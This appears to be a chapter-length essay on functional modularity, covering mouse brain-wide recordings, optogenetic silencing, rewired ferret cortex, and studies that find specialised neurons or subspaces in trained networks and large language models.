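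Cheng's rats may have done worse for reasons largely unrelated to modules. Lee and colleagues used a strain with better eyesight and replaced the corner panels with one large striped wall. However, some of Cheng's cues were scents, so poor eyesight cannot be the whole explanation. Cheng later reviewed the evidence with Newcombe, one of the module's leading critics, in *Is there a geometric module for spatial orientation?*, and they concluded that research on a wide range of species supported only some aspects of the theory. It seems safe to say that many animals process shape differently from other landmarks, but much less safe to say that this process uses no other information.

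### A map of the mouse brain at work

Behaviour can show which information an animal uses, but not which parts of its brain handle it. Neuroscientists used to record from a few regions at a time, usually ones where they expected to find something. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration between research groups in Europe and the United States, instead recorded across most of the mouse brain during a single task. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes the results from 139 mice in 12 laboratories.

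In each trial, a striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel with its front paws to bring the patch to the middle. The mouse got a drop of water for a correct turn, and a burst of noise and a short wait for a wrong one. The patch was sometimes faint or invisible. For a while it appeared on one side in 80% of trials, then switched without warning to appearing mostly on the other, so a mouse could guess better than chance even when it saw nothing.

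The researchers inserted 699 thin probes, each with many recording sites, into 279 brain areas. Software sorted the electrical signals into 621,733 units, each of which was one neuron or a few that the software could not tell apart. Of these, 75,708 passed the tests for a well-isolated single neuron. The main analyses used 62,857 neurons from 201 regions.

One of their methods was decoding, which tests whether a region's activity carries information about something in the task:

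1. The researchers count how often each recorded neuron in the region fires during a short period of every trial.
2. They fit a formula that predicts, for example, the side of the patch from these counts.
3. They fit the same kind of formula to made-up sequences of trials that the mouse never saw. Recordings drift slowly over time, and so do many features of a task, so the two can match by accident.
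4. They credit the region with a signal only if the real sequence gives clearly better predictions than the made-up ones.

Another method compared trials that differed in only one respect, such as the mouse's choice, and tested whether a single neuron fired differently. Together the methods gave very different pictures for different parts of the task:

| Part of the task | Where its signal appeared |
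|---|---|
| Side of the patch | 0.5% of neurons, and at most about 10% in any region |
| Coming choice | 4% of neurons, with some of the strongest signals in the midbrain and hindbrain |
| Reward or error | Nearly every region |
| Speed of the wheel | 163 of 201 regions |

Signals about the patch appeared first in the classical visual areas, within about 35 to 80 milliseconds, and later in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain that also carried the choice. This looks like the map's best evidence for specialised regions, but the number of regions depends on the method. Decoding found visual signals in 40 regions, while a method that combined neurons from all the mice and followed their activity over time found them in 104. Many of the additional signals are probably weak. As with Simon's rooms, the count depends on how small an effect must be before the observer ignores it.

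The reward signal may not mainly reflect reward, because a mouse licks up the water it receives. Activity in many regions rose and fell about ten times a second in time with the licking, and Meshulam and colleagues could not separate the effect of the drink from that of the movements needed to drink it.

### Expectations in visual areas

The mice's guesses about invisible patches raise the question of whether their vision is encapsulated from their expectations. A mouse that expects the patch on the right might combine this expectation with what it sees only when it decides which way to turn, or the expectation might reach the visual areas of its brain. Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, looked for the expectation in the same recordings, during the pause before each patch appeared.

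They found it in 73 of 242 regions, or 30.2%. This count used a lenient threshold, which about 12 regions would pass by chance. When the researchers added brain imaging data and corrected for the number of regions tested, 58 (24.0%) remained. These included the primary visual cortex, the part of the thalamus that passes it signals from the eyes, motor areas, and areas involved in planning.

A mouse that expects the patch on the right might also lean or look that way, so the signal could reflect its posture. The researchers filmed the mice and found that posture and movement did predict the expectation in 38% of the sessions they examined. They then removed the part of the expectation that the video could predict, and brain activity still predicted the rest. Activity in the visual areas also still predicted what was left of the expectation after they removed the part that eye position could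 predict.

The expectation depended mostly on the mouse's own last five or six choices. Information about past actions therefore seems to reach early stages of vision, which is hard to reconcile with a strictly encapsulated visual system. Fodor would probably have asked whether this information changes what the mouse sees. The mice relied on their expectation mainly when the patch was faint or invisible, so a mouse that chose "right" may have been guessing without seeing anything there. The recordings show that the information is available in the visual areas, but not what those areas do with it.

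### Movement signals differ between regions

In *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas*, Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues (2025) give reasons to think that brain regions are specialised even if movement signals are nearly everywhere. They analysed more than 50,000 neurons in mice that heard a high or low tone, waited 1.2 seconds and then licked to the left or right. They predicted how each mouse's neurons would fire from video of its face and paws.

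The predictions worked to some extent throughout the brain, but much better in some places. Video accounted for about 18% of the variation in activity in the medulla, which controls movements of the mouth and tongue, and about 10% in the midbrain. Activity in a frontal motor area best matched movements made about 9 milliseconds later, as expected if it helped to cause them. Activity in areas for touch best matched movements made about 13 milliseconds earlier, as if responding to them.

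Some mice also revealed their choice before they licked, for example by moving a paw or the jaw in a particular way. A neuron that seems to signal the coming choice may therefore only reflect this fidgeting. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues examined trials in which the fidgeting predicted a lick to one side but the mouse licked to the other. Neurons that followed the choice outnumbered those that followed the fidgeting by nearly five to one in the frontal motor area, but the numbers were almost equal in the medulla, so regions that all carry movement signals can still have different jobs.

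### Silencing regions to test what they do

Successful decoding shows that a region contains information in a form that a simple formula can extract. Like activity in a brain scan, it doesn't show that the animal needs the region for the task, or even that other regions use the information. If a kitchen lamp dims whenever the oven heats up, someone could tell from the lamp when the oven is on, but the oven would still work without the lamp. Failure to decode information is only weak evidence that the region lacks it, because the method may be too simple or the probe may have missed the relevant neurons.

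Ablation is a better test, and researchers can do it in mice for a second or less at a time. They breed mice in which blue light activates the nerve cells that inhibit their neighbours. A laser aimed through the skull silences a patch of cortex about a millimetre across or somewhat larger, which recovers when the light goes off. Because the brain has little time to adapt, the results are easier to interpret than those of an old injury.

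Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021), in *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex*, silenced 52 sites, one at a time, while mice did a task much like the International Brain Laboratory's. The mice compared patches on the left and right and turned a wheel towards the stronger one, or held the wheel still if there was no patch. The researchers had also recorded from many of the same areas during the task:

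| Area | Neurons that signalled a patch on the opposite side | Neurons that signalled a coming movement | Effect of silencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual cortex | 25.2% | 2.8% | Fewer choices of the patch on the opposite side |
| Frontal cortex (secondary motor area) | 5.6% | 12.0% | Fewer choices of the patch on the opposite side |
| Primary motor cortex | Hardly any | 15.3% | No effect on choices, but somewhat slower wheel turns |
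| Primary touch cortex | Hardly any | 20.1% | No effect on choices |

The areas with the strongest movement signals were therefore not needed for the mouse to decide whether to move or which way. Stronger laser light did not change whether it moved. The better a site's activity revealed the patch, the larger the effect of silencing it, and the timing of the effect also matched the timing of the activity. Silencing visual cortex had an effect until about 130 milliseconds after the patch appeared, and silencing frontal cortex had an effect from about 50 to 170 milliseconds.

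Meshulam and colleagues write that their map rules out models in which only a limited set of systems serves a given behaviour. Recordings alone can't support such a strong conclusion, since much of the activity they found could resemble the movement signals that Zatka-Haas and colleagues found in motor cortex. Regions below the cortex may well be needed too, but the laser did not reach them.

If either of two regions can do a job, silencing them one at a time will make both look unnecessary. Zatka-Haas and colleagues silenced only one side of the brain in each trial, and they acknowledge that the other side might have compensated, or that movement might depend on many areas together. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes a navigation experiment that silenced both sides at once. Visual areas and others towards the back of the cortex mattered most,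 while motor and touch areas mattered much less. This makes compensation by the other side less worrying, but the task was different, so it doesn't settle the matter for the wheel task.

Experiments with more than one sense give the clearest signs of separable parts. In *Retrosplenial cortex enables context-dependent goal-directed sensorimotor transformation*, mice licked in response to a sound or a touch on a whisker. Silencing auditory cortex reduced licking after sounds, silencing the whisker areas reduced licking after touches, and silencing frontal areas reduced both. This is close to a double dissociation between the sensory areas, with both kinds of trial also needing a frontal stage. *Mouse frontal cortex mediates additive multisensory decisions* similarly found that visual, lateral sensory and frontal sites each affected choices differently when mice combined sights and sounds.

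In the navigation task, by contrast, frontal areas mattered much less. A region may thus be separable from one task and necessary for another.

### How learning spreads a signal

Nearly all these mice had trained for a long time, and training changes where signals appear. In *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making*, Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues (2024) recorded 15,406 units in 51 regions while mice watched moving stripes. The speed of the stripes varied slightly every 50 milliseconds, and the mice had to lick when they detected a lasting increase. Until then they had to stay still, for up to 15 seconds, so the researchers could study the response to the stripes with little interference from movement.

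Neurons that responded to the small changes in speed were most common in the visual system, but in trained mice they also made up 5% to 25% of neurons in most regions outside it. Visual neurons responded only briefly. Those in frontal cortex, the cerebellum and several other regions kept responding for a few hundred milliseconds, so the effects of two changes in quick succession could add up, which neuroscientists call evidence accumulation. The mice's behaviour showed the same pattern, since two fast moments close together made a lick more likely than their separate effects would predict.

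The researchers also recorded from six mice that saw the same stripes but received rewards at random. In these mice, the responses were largely limited to the visual system and parts of the midbrain. Frontal cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum showed no prominent response. The spread of the signal therefore depends on having learned that the stripes matter. Practice spread the relevant information to many more areas, although one might have expected it to concentrate the skill in fewer, based on the idea of a secondary module. Perhaps the mice need only some of those areas for the task. Researchers could test this by silencing the areas one by one, and then several together.

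### Ferrets that see with auditory cortex

Learning changed which regions received visual information but left the brain's main pathways in place. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues changed the pathways themselves in newborn ferrets, whose brains are still immature. They destroyed some of the usual targets of the nerve fibres from the eye and cut the input from the ears to the auditory part of the thalamus. Fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed their signals on to auditory cortex.

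When the ferrets had grown up, many neurons in their auditory cortex responded to light. Some responded most strongly to lines at a particular angle, as neurons in visual cortex do, and those tuned to similar angles lay close together. This arrangement was less orderly than in normal visual cortex.

These recordings did not show whether the animals could use the signals, or whether a flash would seem to them like a light or a sound. Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested this in 2000 with ferrets rewired in only one hemisphere. They trained the animals to go to one spout after a sound and another after a light, showing the light only where the normal hemisphere would process it. They then showed lights in a part of the visual field that the animals could see only through the rewired pathway, and the ferrets went to the spout for lights. The ferrets could also tell fine stripes from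 coarser ones through this pathway, though less sharply than with normal vision.

The experiment is stronger evidence than the activity of visual cortex in people born blind, because the ferrets could process these lights only through the rewired cortex and still responded correctly. The function of a piece of sensory cortex depends largely on the input it receives while it develops. This is further evidence against the strong version of Fodor's claim that modules have a fixed neural architecture, although the rewired cortex was still specialised for its new job.

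In this experiment, as in the people who lost a hemisphere in childhood, the rest of the brain was still developing and could adjust. The experiment therefore does not show that one fully developed region can take over the function of another.

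## Modules in simulated and trained neural networks

Researchers can rerun the evolution of an artificial neural network under tasks and conditions they choose, then measure or disable any part of it, down to single neurons, to see what that part does. Nobody can rerun the evolution of a brain or switch off its nerve cells one at a time. An artificial neuron is a simple unit that multiplies each number it receives from other neurons by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the sum into a number of its own.

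### Changing goals and costly connections

In a simulation of evolution, a program scores many random networks on a task, copies the best ones with small random changes, and repeats this for many generations. Two well-known studies used such simulations to find conditions under which modules appear. *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026) describes the first, in which Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon found in 2005 that modular networks can evolve if the goal keeps changing so that each new goal combines the same subgoals differently. In 2013, Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson found that selection for lower connection costs can also produce modular networks.

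To see why changing goals might help, suppose a network has to report whether a picture shows a cat on the left and a dog on the right, and some generations later whether it shows either of them. A network with one part for cats, one for dogs and a small part that combines their answers has to change only the combining part. A network that mixes everything together may have to change many weights at once, and random changes rarely get many weights right. The modular network is like Simon's thief with the faulty safe, who can set one dial at a time.

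The advantage disappears if the new goals share no subgoals with the old ones, because then there is nothing to keep. It also disappears if the goal never changes, because a non-modular network may solve a fixed problem just as well. Similarly, Hora's method doesn't help him if nobody interrupts his work.

A penalty on connections works differently, because it favours networks that need less wiring now, whether or not they will have to change later. Two groups of ten neurons contain 90 possible pairs within the groups and 100 between them. If the groups do unrelated tasks, the network can drop all 100 connections between them without performing worse. But if both tasks need the same intermediate result, the network with the lowest penalty computes it once and sends it to both groups. A penalty on connections can therefore favour shared parts as well as separate ones, depending on how much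 the tasks have in common.

### Sparsity and competition during training

Most neural networks today get their weights from training rather than from simulated evolution. A program compares the network's answers with the correct ones and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Shi and colleagues added a cost on connections to this process. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 neurons to do five calculations on the same pair of binary numbers, *a* and *b*, each with seven digits: *a* + *b*, *ab*, *a*², *b*² and *a*(*a* + *b*). Training reduced the quantity

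average error on the five calculations + *l* × penalty

where the penalty grows with the absolute size of the weights and *l* sets its strength. With this penalty, shrinking a weight from 0.01 to 0 saves as much as shrinking it from 1.01 to 1, so weights that do nothing useful tend to disappear. A penalty on the squares of the weights would save only 0.0001 in the first case, and therefore tends to leave many small weights in place.

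To find the parts, the researchers silenced each weight in turn and measured how much each answer changed. For each calculation and layer, they kept the quarter of the weights with the largest effects, except any with almost no effect, and set the rest to zero. In networks trained with a strong penalty (*l* = 5), this kept far fewer than a quarter of the weights, yet the reduced network did the calculation it was selected for about as accurately as the full network and did worse on the others. Without the penalty, the parts were larger and worked less well alone. A penalty on squares also gave larger and less specialised parts.

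The early layers had many weights that mattered to several calculations, while the later layers had more that mattered to only one. Shi and colleagues gave weights a higher score the more their influence was concentrated on a single calculation. In the last hidden layer, the median score was 0.28 after training without a penalty and 0.88 with the strong penalty. The early layers probably compute intermediate results that several calculations use, which a penalty on connections would encourage.

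Keeping one part and removing the rest is the reverse of ablation. This test shows that the part is enough for its own task, but not that the other tasks work without it. Two calculations could both pass the test while depending on the same early weights, and removing those weights would ruin both.

Shi and colleagues also connected the parts in new ways. Since *a*(*a* + *b*) equals *a*² + *ab*, a network can compute it by adding and then multiplying, or by computing *a*² and *ab* separately and then adding them. The researchers took the parts for these simpler operations from a single trained network and joined them in both arrangements without further training. At *l* = 5 and above, both arrangements matched or exceeded the original network's accuracy on this calculation.

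This comes close to showing that the parts are replaceable, since the multiplying part worked on output from the adding part, which it had never had to do in this way before. But the experimenters supplied the interface by rounding each intermediate result to binary digits and feeding it back in the network's normal input format. Each part therefore received the kind of input it had learned to use, and never had to use another part's internal activity as input. Recombination also worked in networks without the penalty, although their parts were larger, so the standard format probably mattered more than the parts' compactness.

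A change in training can still affect all the calculations. When Shi and colleagues weighted errors in *ab* five times as heavily as normal, accuracy improved on all five calculations. The same weighting for *a*² improved accuracy on *a*² but reduced it, on average, on the others. For addition, it reduced accuracy on addition and on the other calculations. Even in a network with specialised parts, it was hard to predict how trying to improve one skill would affect the others.

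Competition between groups of neurons can produce specialised parts too. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divided one layer of an image-recognition network into four groups. For each image, only the most active group stayed on. Training rewarded the network for clearly favouring one group for each image and using all four about equally across many images. Neither reward depended on what the images showed, yet individual groups came to respond to broad categories such as dogs or vehicles.

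The researchers measured this with mutual information, which is zero if the choice of group is independent of an image's class and cannot exceed about 1.39 with four groups. It was 0.036 in an ordinary network, where the "groups" were arbitrary blocks of neurons, and 0.649 in the network with competition. The network with competition was almost as accurate as the ordinary one, at 57.8% compared with 58.8%.

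By this measure, the groups had become about 18 times as specialised, but switching them off gave a less impressive result. Rossigneux and Haroun disabled each group in turn and compared the loss of accuracy on the classes that usually activated it with the loss on all other classes:

| Network | Layer | Loss on the group's own classes (points) | Loss on other classes (points) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
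| With competition | Second | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Ordinary | Second | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| With competition | Third | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |
| Ordinary | Third | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |

In the second layer, competition barely changed the difference. It roughly halved the damage to other classes, but a loss of 11 points is still large for a network that was only 58% accurate before the damage. The groups in the third layer were more separable. The high specialisation score was therefore a poor guide to separability.

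The rest of the network also adapted to receiving output from one group at a time. In one run with competition in both layers, accuracy was 59.4% when only the most active group in each layer was on, and 36.2% when all the groups were on. The extra groups were working parts of the same network, but the later layers had not learned to use the groups' combined output.

### Specialised neurons in large language models

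These networks are small, and their designers added a pressure that favours separate parts. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) examines whether ordinary large language models also develop the divisions that neuroscientists have found in the human brain.

They tested six openly available models from 2024 and 2025, which came from four families (Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Qwen) and had 24 to 123 billion parameters, most of them weights. Their 46 tasks fell into four domains, each of which they linked to a different brain network. Formal reasoning, for example, corresponds to the multiple-demand network. Every task consisted of pairs of problems that differ in one detail, which changes the answer:

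| Domain | Number of tasks | Example | Changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | "The keys on the table" (*are*) | "The key on the table" (*is*) |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 132 − 129 = (*3*) | 130 − 129 = (*1*) |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | A hollow rubber duck falls into the bath (*floats*) | A heavy iron chain falls into a pool (*sinks*) |
| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali has won a competition (*joyful*) | Ali has lost it (*sad*) |

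A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between words, and feed-forward layers, which process the information at each word separately. Han and colleagues looked for important neurons in the feed-forward layers, in four steps:

1. They ran the model on both versions of a problem and recorded the activity *z* of every neuron just before the answer.
2. They calculated how strongly the answer depends on each neuron. Let *L* be the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the answer to the changed version. The gradient ∂*L*/∂*z* is the rate at which *L* changes as the neuron's activity changes.
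3. They multiplied the two:

   attribution = (*z* in the original − *z* in the changed version) × ∂*L*/∂*z*

4. They added up these values over all the pairs in a task, and listed the neurons with the highest positive totals. The list contained 0.1% of the model's feed-forward neurons.

Suppose that one neuron has an activity of 2 after "keys" and 0.5 after "key", and that its gradient is 0.4. Its attribution is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Another neuron's activity might differ by 3, but if its gradient is only 0.01 because later layers hardly use it, its attribution is 0.03. A neuron is therefore listed only if its activity changes with the relevant detail and also influences the answer.

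To compare two tasks, the researchers divided the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. This overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. In all six models, it was 3.5 to 5.9 times as high within domains as between them. The researchers also had a program sort the tasks into four groups using only their overlaps. The groups matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

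In the smallest model, each list had 1,311 neurons. Two lists with an overlap of 12.9% have about 300 neurons in common, or 23% of each, so even tasks in the same domain mostly have different neurons on their lists. Two lists with an overlap of 3.0% have about 76 in common, whereas two random lists of this length would have only one or two. The domains therefore share far fewer neurons than they would in a single general system, but far more than they would if they were unrelated.

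### What happens when the neurons are changed

The attribution formula gives only an estimate, because it assumes that the answer changes at a constant rate as a neuron's activity changes. Han and colleagues therefore tested the neurons directly. They took the neurons listed for one task, ran the model on a problem from a different task, and gave those neurons the activity they would have had in the changed version of that problem. For example, while the model completed "The keys on the table", these neurons were given the activity they would have had for "The key on the table".

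This reduced accuracy by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they did not. The results for each domain were as follows:

| Domain of the changed neurons | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on other tasks in the domain (points) | Loss on tasks in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
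| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The average of 25.9 points depends heavily on formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 comparisons within domains. If all four domains counted equally, the average would be about 19 points.

Language was the most separable ability. Han and colleagues asked one model why a rubber band left in a hot car behaves differently from a fresh one. When they switched off its language neurons, the model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right. When they switched off its physical reasoning neurons instead, it wrote grammatical sentences but reached wrong conclusions. This is a single example, and it required switching off 5% of the neurons rather than 0.1%, but it resembles a double dissociation.

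The evidence for a social module is weaker. The loss within the social domain was four times the loss elsewhere, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.074). The difference between the effects of social neurons and other neurons on social tasks was not significant either (p = 0.146). With only nine tasks, the test could easily have missed a real difference. The social tasks also range across emotions, beliefs, goals, social roles and moral norms, so the models may handle them with several systems that have little in common.

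Giving neurons misleading activity can do more harm than disabling them, because the rest of the network may still rely on the false signal. In one of the 32-billion-parameter models, Han and colleagues also set the listed neurons to zero. The losses within domains were then only 8.5 points for language, 6.2 for formal reasoning, 3.7 for physical reasoning and 1.5 for social reasoning, and the losses in other domains were below 1 point. The damage was still concentrated within each domain, but the model could evidently do most of its work without these neurons. The lists identify neurons that can be used to strongly influence a skill, but they probably leave out much of what produces it.

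### How far the separation extends

The main analysis covered only the top 0.1% of neurons, and the separation between domains weakens as the lists get longer. With the top 5%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them. In the model with 32 billion parameters, changing the top 5% of a task's neurons lowered scores by 43.0 points on tasks in the same domain and 16.6 points on tasks in other domains. Longer lists will overlap more in any case, but the damage to other domains matters in practice. Changing only the most important neurons for arithmetic might leave other skills almost intact, while a larger change would probably harm them too.

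Han and colleagues did not analyse individual neurons or heads in the attention layers, which all tasks might depend on in similar ways. They also measured activity only at the last position before the answer, so they could have missed earlier steps in which several domains use the same neurons.

The domains are partly a matter of judgement. Researchers have scanned people's brains during some tasks of these kinds, such as reading computer code, but many of the 46 tasks have never been tested this way. Han and colleagues assigned those tasks to brain networks based on what neuroscientists generally believe each network does, and they call these assignments hypotheses. The resemblance to the brain is therefore less certain than the fact that some tasks have more neurons in common than others.

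Tasks in the same domain also use similar words, which could make them activate the same neurons even if the model did no domain-specific reasoning. To check this, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by similarity of wording instead of by the neurons they activated. The best of four wording-based methods scored 0.39 for agreement with the domains, compared with 0.78 for grouping by neurons. This is good evidence that vocabulary is not the whole explanation. The layout of the problems may still have contributed, since seven of the nine physical tasks used the same template with two solved examples.

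Their other check used GPT-2, an early language model with only 124 million parameters. The researchers counted a pair of problems as a success only if the model got both versions right, which would happen 25% of the time by guessing. GPT-2 succeeded on 77% of the language pairs, but on only 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social reasoning pairs. It did worse than guessing on the reasoning pairs because it usually gave the same answer to both versions.

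In GPT-2, the overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap between them, mostly because of the language tasks. Without those tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6 and was of borderline statistical significance. GPT-2 separated language from everything else but hardly separated the three kinds of reasoning. On Han and colleagues' measure of effect size, GPT-2 scored 0.37 and the large models at least 0.68, so they overstate the contrast when they call GPT-2's modularity an order of magnitude weaker.

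The comparison makes it less likely that the test materials alone produced the modules. It cannot show that learning to reason created them, because GPT-2 also differs from the large models in size and training. If a model gives the same answer to both versions of a problem, there is also little difference in output for the attribution formula to trace. It would be better to compare copies of one large model saved at different stages of training, because researchers could see whether the separation appears when the model learns to reason.

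Earlier studies had given less clear results. According to Han and colleagues, Michael Hanna and colleagues (2026) compared tasks about the form of language, such as grammar and word meanings, with tasks that use language for reasoning or recalling facts, and found only some separation between the two. Han and colleagues object that the second category combines abilities that depend on different brain networks. In 2025, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues used the localiser method from brain imaging to find neurons in language models that were needed for language tasks, but their results for reasoning were mixed.

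The difference may come partly from the methods. A localiser selects neurons by their activity, while attribution selects them by their effect on an answer. A neuron's activity and its effect can differ, as they did for movement signals in the mouse's motor cortex. Language models probably separate grammar from reasoning to some degree. The finer division of reasoning is supported mainly by Han and colleagues' results, and is weakest for social reasoning.

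The search method can also make modules look more separate than they are. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, recorded how active each neuron in several smaller models was on many texts. Their program sorted neurons and texts into matching groups, so that each group of neurons was as active as possible on its own texts, and avoided very small groups. The groups of neurons matched recognisable topics, although nobody had named the topics in advance. But the program had to put every neuron into exactly one group, so the groups would not have overlapped even if every neuron served several topics. The lack of overlap is therefore no evidence that the groups are separable.

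### Modules that cut across neurons

All these methods look for modules by sorting neurons or weights. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that such methods can miss modules, because a network may keep two computations separate in its patterns of activity even if every neuron takes part in both.

Two tasks can be separable even when they share the same neurons. For example, task A might depend on the sum of two neurons' activities, *x* and *y*, and task B on their difference. If *x* is 5 and *y* is 3, the sum is 8 and the difference is 2. Silencing either neuron changes both quantities, so neither neuron belongs to a single task. But setting *x* to 1 and *y* to −1 reduces the sum to 0 and leaves the difference at 2, which disables task A without affecting task B.

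On a graph with *x* and *y* as its axes, the sum and the difference correspond to two directions at right angles, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees lines each task up with one of them. If task B depended on *x* alone, the directions would not be at right angles, and no rotation would line the axes up with both. Setting *y* to −5 and leaving *x* at 5 would still disable task A alone, but finding the right change would require a general linear map, which can stretch and slant the axes as well as rotate them.

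Saha and colleagues therefore searched for modules at three levels: sets of neurons, directions after a rotation, and directions after a general linear map. A group of such directions is a subspace. At each level, they looked for one subspace for task A, another for task B, and a remainder for everything else.

They applied this to networks of 256 neurons that had learned 11 simple tasks modelled on animal experiments. In one task, the network had to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In another, it had to report which of two stimuli was stronger. The researchers removed one subspace at every time step while the network was working and measured the loss of accuracy on both tasks. They summarised the results in a dissociation score:

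score = smaller of the two intended losses − larger of the two unintended losses

or zero if this is negative. If removing the subspace for task A costs 60 points on A and 10 on B, and removing the one for task B costs 50 on B and 5 on A, the score is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

The result depended on the activation function, which converts a neuron's summed input into its output. Softplus outputs are never negative and have no upper limit, while tanh outputs always lie between −1 and 1.

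| Level of the search | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, a more thorough search for the best sets of neurons reached only 0.08. Removing either subspace did much less harm to the other task than switching off neurons did, so someone who tested the network only by switching off neurons would wrongly conclude that the two tasks were inseparable.

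A flexible enough search might produce a separation that has no basis in the network, so Saha and colleagues tested for this. In a different set of networks, which judged either the motion or the colour of a display, the map they found scored 0.26 on average. Random maps with the same amount of stretching scored about 0.001, and maps fitted after shuffling the correct answers scored 0.01. The method also failed, as it should, to separate two tasks that both compared the strength of stimuli, one of them with a delay, and never scored above 0.052. The separation therefore depends on the network and on how much the tasks have in common.

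The networks that judged motion and colour also show that activity can carry information about a task without being needed to perform it. A single direction of activity predicted the strength of the motion well, but removing it changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. Removing a subspace of 15 directions reduced accuracy on motion by about 39% and on colour by less than 4%.

Saha and colleagues removed subspaces this way only in these small recurrent networks, in which activity feeds back from one moment to the next. For image and language models they used retrieval, a weaker test. With language models, they took a sentence, found the sentences with the most similar activity in one subspace, and checked whether these shared its grammar or meaning. For example, a sentence about whales breathing through blowholes should be close in the grammar subspace to one about snakes smelling through their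 tongues, and close in the meaning subspace to its own paraphrases.

They scored each subspace by how much more often it found the right kind of match than the other subspace did, as a fraction of its own success rate. When they searched using sets of neurons, the scores in one language model were 0.33 for grammar and 0.16 for meaning. When they first applied a general linear map, the scores were 0.94 and 0.66. In an image model, sets of neurons barely separated a picture's subject from its artistic style, but applying such a map first separated them well.

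Retrieval shows that information about grammar and meaning lies in different directions. The summary of their paper describes these results as dissociations under ablation, but retrieval does not remove anything, so it does not show that the model would still produce grammatical text if it lost the directions for meaning. The results from the small networks make that plausible, but it would have to be tested separately.

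Fedorenko and her colleagues found no part of the human language network that responded to grammar but not to word meaning. Grammar and meaning might still be separate there, as in the model, if they correspond to different patterns of activity across the same nerve cells. Saha and colleagues found that activity in the model's meaning subspace predicted brain responses to sentences better than activity in its grammar subspace, and that the model's complete activity predicted them best. These findings are compatible with separate patterns in the brain but don't demonstrate them.

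Han and colleagues found separation between neurons, while Saha and colleagues often found it only between directions. These results are compatible because the two studies examined different things. Han and colleagues compared broad domains, using neurons inside the feed-forward layers. Saha and colleagues compared grammar with meaning, using a layer's overall output averaged over all the words of a sentence. Han and colleagues count grammar and meaning as one domain. A model might well have fairly specialised neurons for language and for arithmetic, while grammar and meaning within language are separable only as directions.

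How easily one task can be changed without harming another depends on whether the tasks use different neurons or the same neurons in different directions. Damage to a few neurons will probably harm only one task in the first case, but it will harm both in the second, where only someone who knows the right directions can disable one task alone. Researchers can calculate such a change in an artificial network because they can set the activity of every neuron, which a surgeon removing tissue cannot do. Replacing the part is harder still, because a subspace has no neurons of its own, and new weights for one task would have to preserve the other's pattern in every neuron they share.

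### What the resemblance to brains shows

Han and colleagues suggest that modularity may be a general principle of intelligent systems, since brains and language models developed similar divisions through very different processes. They compare this with wings, which evolved separately in bats and birds. A structure that appears twice under different conditions is probably a good solution to a problem both systems share.

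They also use the comparison to test the idea that brains have modules because modules save energy. Active nerve cells use a lot of energy, and giving each task its own cells keeps most of them inactive. Training a language model does not penalise it for the number of neurons active on a given text, so if modules form anyway, the need to save energy cannot be necessary for them. The argument is sound, but energy use may still have strengthened the divisions in brains.

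Han and colleagues prefer to explain the modules by interference between computations. To predict the last pages of a detective novel, a model may need grammar, logic, knowledge of how bullets travel and an idea of what the suspects want. If these computations used the same neurons, they could disturb each other while the model was running, and training on one could overwrite what the model had learned about another. Separate neurons would reduce both problems. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it. Researchers could test it by varying the amount of interference during training, for example by changing how often the same text requires several kinds of reasoning, and measuring whether more interference leads to more separate modules.

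The comparison with wings is flawed because birds and bats evolved wings independently, whereas language models learn from text that people wrote, so their organisation is not independent of human minds. People write about sums, feelings and falling objects in different words and often in different documents. A model might divide its neurons along these lines because human writing is divided that way. Han and colleagues controlled for similar wording in the test problems, but not in the text from which the models learned.

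Some of their results are hard to explain by topic alone. Arithmetic and computer code look quite different, and the answers to some of the code problems were words such as "apple", yet these tasks shared more neurons with each other than with physical or social reasoning. People also use the multiple-demand network for both. But text about code often contains arithmetic, so the models could have learned the connection from their training data.

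Networks that never saw human text have developed specialised parts, so specialisation does not depend on learning from people. This happened in the networks that Shi and colleagues trained on binary arithmetic and in the softplus networks that learned simple laboratory tasks. But these networks had to do only a few artificial tasks, so they could not have developed divisions between language, physical reasoning and social reasoning. It is unknown whether an intelligent system would arrive at those divisions without human text.

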